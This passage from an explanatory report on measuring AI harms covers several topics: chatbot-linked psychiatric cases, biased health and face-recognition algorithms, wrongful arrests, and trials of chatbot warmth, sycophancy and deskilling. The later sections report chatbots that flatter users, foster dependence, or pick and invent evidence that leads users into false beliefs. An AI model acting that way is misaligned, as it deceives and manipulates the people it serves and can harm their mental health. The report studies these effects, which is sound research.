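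The 38 are 0.07% of the patients. Estimating the risk of using a chatbot would require the number of patients who used one, which the records don't contain. If a tenth of the patients did, the share would be 0.7%, and if half did, 0.14%. The true share could be much higher in either case, because staff weren't routinely required to ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI". The 0.07% matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence.

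Some of the 38 might also have deteriorated without a chatbot. People with psychosis often build whatever technology is around them into their delusions, and a note that a patient's beliefs grew stronger during long chats can't show what would have happened without the chats. Østergaard nevertheless argues, in Healthcare in Europe, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The cases are a good reason for clinicians to ask about chatbot use, but they don't show how large the risk is.

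The number of such notes clearly rose over the period. Østergaard thinks the rise came partly from staff becoming more aware of chatbots, and ChatGPT was not released until three months in. If clinics asked every patient the same question about chatbot use and recorded every answer, including from patients who had no trouble, they could calculate what share of chatbot users had trouble. The trend would also depend much less on what staff happened to notice.

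## Measuring who is harmed

A rate for a whole population can hide a group that fares much worse, as with the invented chatbot whose overall harm rate fell while the rate among teenagers doubled. Splitting the figures by group reveals the gap but doesn't explain it. A group may suffer more because the system affects its members more often, because it makes more mistakes about them, or because each mistake costs them more. The three multiply:

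*expected harm per person = exposure × error rate × severity*

Exposure is the number of uses or decisions per person, the error rate is the share that go wrong, and severity is the average damage per error.

Suppose that a welfare office's software reviews claims for fraud and wrongly suspends payments in 1% of its reviews, for tenants and homeowners alike:

| | Tenants | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
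| Reviews per 1,000 people | 400 | 100 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrongful suspensions per 1,000 people | 4 | 1 |
| Average loss per wrongful suspension | $600 | $150 |
| Loss per 1,000 people | $2,400 | $150 |

Tenants lose 16 times as much as the other group, but an auditor who compared only the error rates would find no difference. The software reviews tenants four times as often, and a missed payment costs them four times as much because they fall behind on rent. Making the software more accurate would help both groups, but tenants would still lose 16 times as much. To narrow the gap, the office would have to review fewer tenants or restore their payments faster.

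Differences in severity alone can create a gap between groups. In the survey of image-based abuse, men and women experienced abuse at equal rates, but women described greater harm.

### Who uses AI, and who is subject to it

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between *personal* exposure, which is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice, and *ambient* exposure, which reaches people regardless of their own choices. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an insurer use software to judge their claim, or wait longer in an emergency department because of its triage software.

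For personal exposure, they use AmeriSpeak, a representative survey of 1,163 American adults from 2025. Overall, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but use varied greatly:

| Measure | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never use AI | No high school diploma | 73% |
| Rarely or never use AI | Bachelor's degree or higher | 41% |
| Use AI daily | No college education | 8% |
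| Use AI daily | College-educated | 20–21% |
| Use AI for health | Black adults | 30% |
| Use AI for health | White adults | 16% |
| Use AI for health | Hispanic adults | 9% |

Black adults will probably experience more of any harm or benefit that AI health advice causes. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the high figure reflects poorer health and less affordable care, which is plausible but untested.

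They also warn that the racial breakdowns come from small samples. The highest rate of daily use, 30%, is for a combined category of Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial adults, with only 112 respondents. Even for a simple random sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 38%, and a single figure for such different people means little. The education gap is more reliable because it is so large.

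Parikh and colleagues say that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. The AmeriSpeak figures therefore supply only the first term of the formula.

Institutions can make exposure unequal too. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) relays figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published. In 2025, officers in South Wales chose to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children with a smartphone and compare the scans with police photographs. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the area's population.

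Minorities make up 7% of the population but 24% of scans, so officers scanned them about 4.2 times as often as everyone else relative to population (24/7 divided by 76/93). They account for 11% of arrests, so the ratio relative to arrests is about 2.6. The second ratio accounts for differences in who comes into contact with the police, but it would hide part of the disparity if officers also arrest minorities too readily. Both ratios show a disparity in whom officers scan, which exists before the software makes any errors.

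### A health algorithm that passed the wrong test

The best-known audit of unequal errors is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It drew on records from 2013 to 2015 to examine software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital studied, the software scored every patient. Those in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

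The researchers used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

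The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the software in effect treated care they hadn't received as unnecessary. To explain the gap, the researchers point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medicine.

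An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have approved the software. Finding the gap required a measure of need independent of the developer's. A count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. That error would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may be larger.

The audit's most quoted finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones based on their actual health, which can't be known in advance. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the model predicted costs and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled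 the Black share, but this realistic correction achieved much less than the simulated one.

Doctors' judgement only slightly increased the share of Black patients in the programme. Among patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if clinics had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a first step towards a future version of the product. The reduction was measured on stored data, and the paper doesn't report whether any patient received more care.

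### Error rates in face recognition

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software, and the results became public in December 2025. It measured the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches that return a candidate although the person isn't in the database. A report collected by the AI Incident Database gives the rates at a lower setting, meaning one at which the software accepts weaker resemblances:

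| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate | False candidates in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people is well over 100 times the rate for white people, and the rates for Black women and Black men differ 25-fold. An audit that split its results by race and by sex, but not by both together, would have missed where most of the errors fall.

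A stricter setting returns fewer wrong candidates but also fewer right ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces that knew of the bias successfully opposed a more accurate version, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says showed "no statistically significant" bias. That result is less reassuring if the test was small, because a small test can miss a large difference.

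American tests of face recognition show how much the choice of algorithm matters. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports on the September 2026 results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests how well algorithms can tell whether two photographs show the same person. This is easier than searching a database of millions. Differences between demographic groups persist, but *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* (Biometric Update) notes that they are very small for the top-ranked algorithms. Face recognition therefore has no single error rate, and a police force needs the figures for its own software at the setting it uses.

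A false candidate harms nobody if officers check it properly. The British government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expressed confidence that training and procedures protect the public from the bias, and asked the police inspectorate to look into it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' November 2026 report, which found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. These findings weaken the government's argument considerably, but they don't include the number of people wrongly arrested.

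### Known arrests and missing searches

In the United States, the evidence consists mostly of individual arrests. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 people for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group. The list is incomplete because it omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a bad cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank.

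The harm from these arrests varies widely. Police in Detroit held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail on Maryland warrants and lost her job. Counting each case as one wrongful arrest leaves out the severity of the harm, the last term of the formula.

Most of the known victims are Black. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* put the figure at nine of the 10 cases then public, though several later ones involve white people. This doesn't establish that the software errs more often for Black people, because police may also run more searches for Black suspects. Suppose that a city's searches lead to ten wrongful arrests, seven of Black people and three of white people, and that a false match usually has the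 same race as the suspect:

| Searches for Black suspects | Searches for white suspects | Wrongful arrests per search, Black | Wrongful arrests per search, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 400 | 600 | 1.75% | 0.5% |

The arrests are the same in both rows. In the first row, exposure explains the whole disparity. In the second, Black people face 3.5 times the risk per search because of the software, the officers or both.

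No national count of police face-recognition searches exists for the United States, but figures for some departments are public. Detroit's police ran 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one led to Woodruff's arrest, a rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.03% to 5.4%). CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), from a company that sells face-recognition software, gives about 26,000 searches for New York, where the ACLU lists one wrongful arrest. If the two New York figures cover the same period, Detroit's known rate is about 260 times higher.

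Detroit's searches were probably not that much more dangerous than New York's. One arrest is very little to base a rate on in either city, and there may be other New York cases that are unknown. New York police dispute that they have made any false arrests from face matches, but public defenders describe another man whom police held for a month in 2022.

The number of searches also doesn't show everyone at risk. Williams was exposed because her photograph was in a database that somebody searched, not because police in Oklahoma suspected her of anything. Each photograph that a police force keeps exposes one more person to a false match, and British inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. A full account of exposure would include the people in the database as well as the people police are looking for.

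Live facial recognition provides a clearer denominator because the system counts every face it scans. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match, or about 0.2 per 100,000 faces. This rate can't be compared with the British database's much higher error rates because it is per passer-by and theirs are per search. One false match is also too few to show whether any group is at greater risk.

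### Hiring and welfare decisions

Hiring has much less evidence as good as the hospital audit. Santoro points out that vendors don't report how many applicants their software screens, and that no regulator tracks those decisions at scale. The documented cases come largely from litigation, such as the suits over Workday's recruitment platform. Lawsuits, like news reports, can show what happened to particular people but not how often it happens. Santoro also cites research in which AI recruitment found stronger candidates overall, but gaps by race and gender persisted.

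An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people in a programme. This figure is unusually informative for a welfare case because it is a share of everyone exposed to the algorithm, but it doesn't show which groups lost most.

When real decision records are available, the usual first check in American employment is the *80% rule*. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 25% of women receive offers, at least 20% of men should. The rule is easy to apply, but it reveals little about why rates differ and is unreliable in small samples. An employer who hires three of 12 women and two of 12 men fails, but would pass by hiring one more of the men.

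Researchers without access to such records often test a system with invented applicants instead. They submit two applications that are identical except for a name associated with a particular ethnic group or sex, so any difference in the results must come from the name. But Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. A real applicant's ethnicity may also affect which school they attended, who gave them a reference and whether they have career gaps.

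The hospital software shows how serious this limitation is. It ignored race, so it would have given identical scores to two invented patients who had the same insurance claims but different races, and it would have passed the test. The problem appeared only in real records, where equally sick patients had different claims. Software that predicts supervisors' ratings could also pass, even if supervisors rate some groups unfairly.

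In real records, a difference in acceptance rates between groups may reflect real differences in qualifications. Tests that use matched applications from invented applicants avoid this problem, but they measure outputs rather than harm because no real person loses a job. The two methods work best together, since records show whether outcomes differ and matched applications test one possible cause.

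### Why rates by group are often missing

Many organisations never record the characteristics they would need to measure who is harmed. The hospital audit was possible because patients had stated their own race in hospital records. Developers of coding agents and chatbots usually have no such information, and inferring it from names or photographs would introduce errors that differ between groups.

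Privacy law is another obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act contains an exception, under strict conditions, for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to detect and correct bias. A cautious company may decide it is safest not to collect the data, which also leaves it with no evidence of discrimination to disclose.

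Even with complete records, differences in harm are hard to detect when a group is small. An auditor needs about 2,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that an error affects 2% of one and 1% of the other. If the smaller group is 5% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 46,000 people to include enough of its members. Deliberately oversampling that group requires far fewer people. Combining small groups also increases the numbers, but it can hide differences between them. In the face-recognition test, the average for Black people did not describe the results for either men or women.

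Complaints are a poor measure of who is harmed because some people are less able to complain than others. Suppose a system harms 100 people in each of two groups, and 20% of those harmed in the first group complain but only 5% in the second. The records will show 20 cases from the first group and five from the second. Some people can't complain at all because they don't know a system was involved. The AI Incident Database describes Americans who never learned that face recognition had played a part in their arrest. According to Yu and Wessler, police concealed its role from the court when they applied for a warrant in Williams's case.

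Sometimes the figures exist but don't reach the people who need them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told earlier about the bias in the police software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Objections to collecting the data

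A system can discriminate even if it never sees race or sex. The software in the hospital audit had no access to race, but its scores were still biased because costs reflected the effects of unequal treatment. A criminal record can introduce the same kind of bias where police have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Some people argue that not collecting data on race or sex is the fairest policy because a system can't discriminate without it, and the hospital audit comes close to refuting this. Auditors can also hold the data separately, so that the system making the decisions never receives it.

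The privacy objection is stronger. A list of people's ethnicity, disabilities or sexual orientation can leak, and a later government or employer may use it against them. Storing the data separately reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even published totals can expose individuals, as when a firm with two disabled applicants reports that it rejected half of them. Auditors can withhold figures for such small groups, make answering voluntary and survey only a sample. But the people who decline to answer may be those with the most reason to fear discrimination, which would bias the results.

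Categories can also be too crude. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black only as Black, so they could not study people with several identities. This is a good reason to report finer groups where samples are large enough, though they still found the fault using the crude categories.

Others worry that measuring bias lends respectability to systems that shouldn't exist. Kusner and Loftus partly agree, arguing that more accurate predictive policing wouldn't resolve many of the ethical problems of the criminal justice system, and that collecting more data is sometimes the wrong answer. But measurement can also lead an organisation to pause a system. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The case for collecting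 sensitive data seems strongest where a system already makes consequential decisions about people who can't opt out, because its errors affect them whether or not anyone measures those errors.

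## Showing that AI caused the harm

People who confide in chatbots may be lonelier or more depressed than people who don't, but distressed people also have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are depressed, that 60% of them and 20% of the others confide in a chatbot, and that the chatbot affects nobody's mood. Then 120 of the 280 users (43%) are depressed, compared with 80 of the 720 non-users (11%). A survey would find depression almost four times as common among users, even though the chatbot did not cause the difference.

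Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may also make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that AI may then make them lonelier. The evidence for the more surprising claim depends on which measure is used, and the researchers warn that their analyses were exploratory.

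### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

The *causal effect* of an exposure is the difference between what happened to people who had it and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so every method must estimate it from other people or from the same people at another time.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to show that AI caused a harm. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, any differences between the two groups beforehand are due to chance, including differences the researchers never thought to measure. But trials are usually short, and researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot they believe is dangerous.

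Companies also release features in some places before others, which allows a comparison called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a companion app adds a memory feature in one region in March and in another in September. Between March and September, psychiatric emergencies rise from 50 to 58 per 100,000 people in the first region and from 48 to 52 in the second. The feature's estimated effect is 4 more emergencies per 100,000 people (8 − 4), assuming the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

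Cohort studies follow people over time and compare those who use AI more with those who use it less, adjusting for initial differences between the groups. They can run for years and include vulnerable people, but they can't adjust for factors nobody recorded, such as a break-up that made someone both depressed and keen to talk to a chatbot.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent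 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect in the revised version of the paper. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that a small number of participants used ChatGPT for far longer than required and were more likely to end the trial with lower well-being than they started with.

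In this trial, the researchers randomised which version of ChatGPT participants used, but participants decided how long to use it. Someone whose relationship collapsed in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for an hour a night, and might have finished the month lonelier even without those conversations. The trial therefore doesn't show that heavy use caused loneliness, and its result on heavy use is as open to reverse causation as a survey result.

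The same problem affects an earlier finding in favour of voice. The companion paper reports that voice users tended to have better well-being than text users "when controlling for usage time". But being assigned to voice or text may have affected how long people then used it, so controlling for usage time can undo the randomisation. If a pleasant voice kept unhappy people talking, voice and text users with equal usage would be different sorts of people.

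The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely. The null results don't rule out small effects either, because with about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for starting levels makes the comparison more sensitive.

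Researchers could randomise heavy use indirectly by giving a random half of heavy users a daily limit. Suppose the limit cuts their average use from 25 minutes a day to 10, and they finish 1.5 points less lonely than the other half. If the limit affected loneliness only by reducing time on the chatbot, each minute of daily use adds 0.1 points of loneliness. This holds even if some people ignore the limit, because the calculation uses the average reduction among everyone given the limit.

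### Trials that changed how the chatbot behaves

Later trials randomised the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity to set precisely how warm each version was. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

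The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their intention to seek AI companionship. Attachment was greatest at moderate warmth, because the most effusive version put people off. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This null result is much more informative than those of the OpenAI and MIT trial because it rules out all but very small average effects over a month.

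Kirk and colleagues also calculate a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to suffer the outcome. Here the outcome was growing sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which 23% of all participants did. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency. The number needed to harm was 23 for the warm versions compared with the cold ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (1/23). Because the pattern isn't a diagnosis, this doesn't mean that one more person becomes addicted for every 23 users.

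In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to affirm whatever the user thinks. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people.

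The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The difference is also an estimate of the effect of sycophancy, not of using a chatbot. But random assignment rules out the explanation that dissatisfied people chose the flattering version. Sycophancy can also have effects within a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on conflicts with others, with 1,604 participants. Those who received sycophantic replies became less willing to consider their own part in the conflict.

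### Following users for a year

A month may be too short to detect harms such as the gradual loss of friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Those who used it more at the time of the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjustment for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

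Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same data. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where the direction of causation is clear, the sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce time with others, although three weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse.

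The estimated effect was also small. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Nearly two thirds of participants didn't return for the follow-up, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but the correction wouldn't account for heavy users who dropped out while doing unusually well or badly.

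Changes to companion apps offer another source of evidence. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit posts around 30 events in which a platform shut down, restricted or altered its companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately afterwards. However, except where users lost access completely, the study included only events that had provoked a documented negative reaction. This makes a rise in distress likely, so the average can't be used to predict the effect of an ordinary update. The study also estimates the effect of losing a companion, which could be painful whether or not having one was harmful.

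Reddit posts can also show what happens after people start using AI companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched people who posted about companions with three similar groups (users of other chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who didn't post about AI), then compared how each group's language changed. Do and colleagues summarise the results as mixed, since users described emotional support but several kinds of distressed language increased. Matching can't rule out that people begin posting about a companion just as their lives are getting worse.

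### A possible mechanism for delusional spirals

The chat logs of harmed users show delusions growing over long conversations, but can't show whether the chatbot's agreement caused them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether such agreement could cause delusions. A simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion and the chatbot responds. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot shares one at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports what she just said.

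The user reasons perfectly but believes the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds in favour of the claim it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A "catastrophic" spiral means reaching 99% confidence in the false claim, or odds of 99 to 1. That takes 12 more replies in favour of the false claim than of the true one, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever reaching that confidence is (0.4/0.6)¹², which is less than 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, the chance is about 50%, because the first opinion the user happens to express determines what she hears from then on.

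Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly. A warned user was safer with a chatbot that flattered constantly than with one that flattered about half the time, since constant flattery is easier to notice.

The simulation shows that sycophancy is enough to mislead even a perfectly rational person, so a spiral needn't mean that the user was ill or careless. It doesn't measure how often real people develop delusions. Chandra and colleagues chose the starting beliefs, the quality of the evidence and the number of rounds arbitrarily. If each piece of evidence pointed to the truth 55% of the time instead of 60%, reaching 99% confidence in a belief would take 23 more replies for it than against it, instead of 12.

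An experiment with real people supports one step of the mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. However, the experiment measured overconfidence about a puzzle, which is very different from psychosis.

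### Skills that fade slowly

A pupil who learns less, or a doctor who becomes less observant, may never notice the loss. Measuring it requires taking the AI away and then testing people.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a trial that tested how AI affected learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes, a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version of the chatbot that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers. Every pupil then sat an exam without AI.

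| Group | Practice scores, compared with books and notes | Exam scores, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the harm. The study is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the lower scores, but each exam came right after practice, so it measured how much pupils had absorbed that day. The gap could have grown or closed by the end of the year. The standard chatbot also solved only about half of the problems correctly, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes. That might reduce the harm, or increase it by making copying more rewarding.

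A later experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to schoolchildren or weak models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The trial was small. Like the earlier experiment, it tested people soon after the task, so neither measures a loss that accumulates over years.

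The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

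The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but nobody randomised its introduction, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with the software. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection with the software was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate. If the software helps at all, this suggests either that the doctors' skills had declined or that they were seeing patients with fewer adenomas, and the data don't show which.

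Centres that never adopted the software would have provided a useful comparison, since a similar fall there would suggest that changes in patients or workload were the cause. A trial could provide stronger evidence by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then testing them all on the same recorded examinations.

### A cohort study of teenage depression

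Parikh and colleagues argue that studying AI through short experiments is like studying diet through a single meal in a laboratory, and that AI needs the kind of long population studies used for air pollution and tobacco. Surveys and usage logs can measure personal exposure, which is people's own use of AI. To study ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they use AI, researchers would more often compare regions, or periods before and after a policy change.

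AI can also play different roles in a causal analysis:

| Role | Meaning | Example from Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI affects health itself | A teenager's use of a companion chatbot affects depression |
| Confounder | AI influences both the exposure under study and the outcome | Recommendation algorithms distort a study of social media and depression |
| Mediator | AI carries the effect of something else | Income affects access to better AI, which affects health decisions |
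| Effect modifier | AI strengthens or weakens another effect | Decision software reduces the harm from a doctor's inexperience |

The role AI use plays determines what an analyst should adjust for. In a study of income and health, adjusting for AI use as though it were a confounder would remove the part of income's effect that works through AI use. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the last two roles have little direct evidence so far.

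As an example, they outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression at ages 13 to 17. It would enrol teenagers who had never been diagnosed with depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs. The outcome would be a new diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire. Researchers would also record earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

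Mood would be the hardest thing to adjust for. A teenager's mood in March may affect chatbot use in April, but it may also be a result of chatbot use in February. Adjusting for it in the usual way would hide the part of the harm that comes through mood, and ignoring it would mix up cause and effect. One solution is to give more weight to teenagers whose chatbot use was unlikely given their history, such as those who were in low spirits but hardly used it. In the weighted data, past mood would no longer predict use.

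Such a study would also have to be large. If 8% of light users and 10% of heavy users became depressed, researchers would need about 3,200 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they weighted the data.

### Changing models and people who don't use them

A year-long study of ChatGPT use may cover several different models. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models or its moderation during their study. If a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic in June, the annual average describes neither version accurately. Even on a single day, the chatbot adapts to each user, so one teenager can spend an hour getting homework help while another spends it in a romantic conversation.

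Results stay useful for longer when researchers study a property of chatbots, such as warmth. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same warmth scale as their experimental versions of Llama, where 0 was the unaltered model and 1 the warmest version. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and attachment peaked at 0.5. Researchers can rate a new model this way and estimate its effect without waiting for another trial, as long as warmth affects people similarly in more capable models.

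AI can also affect people who don't use it, which biases comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose AI companions spread through a school. The share of lonely pupils rises from 20% to 25% among users, and from 20% to 23% among non-users, because their friends are now less available. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 2 percentage points, although the companions increased loneliness by 5 points among users and 3 points among non-users. Randomly assigning whole schools to have companions or not would capture both effects, because the comparison pupils would be in schools without them.

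Researchers can test for such spillovers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Among patients without access, the researchers found no difference in clinical outcomes between those whose doctors also saw chatbot users and those whose doctors didn't. This makes the comparison between patients with and without access more trustworthy, though a spillover might appear if most of a doctor's patients used the chatbot.

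### Harm caused and harm prevented

The same chatbot may push one person towards suicide and persuade another to call for help. *Net harm* is the harm that AI causes minus the harm it prevents. A government that counts only the harm caused could ban a product that saves lives, but a company could use vague claims about harm prevented to excuse almost any harm its product causes.

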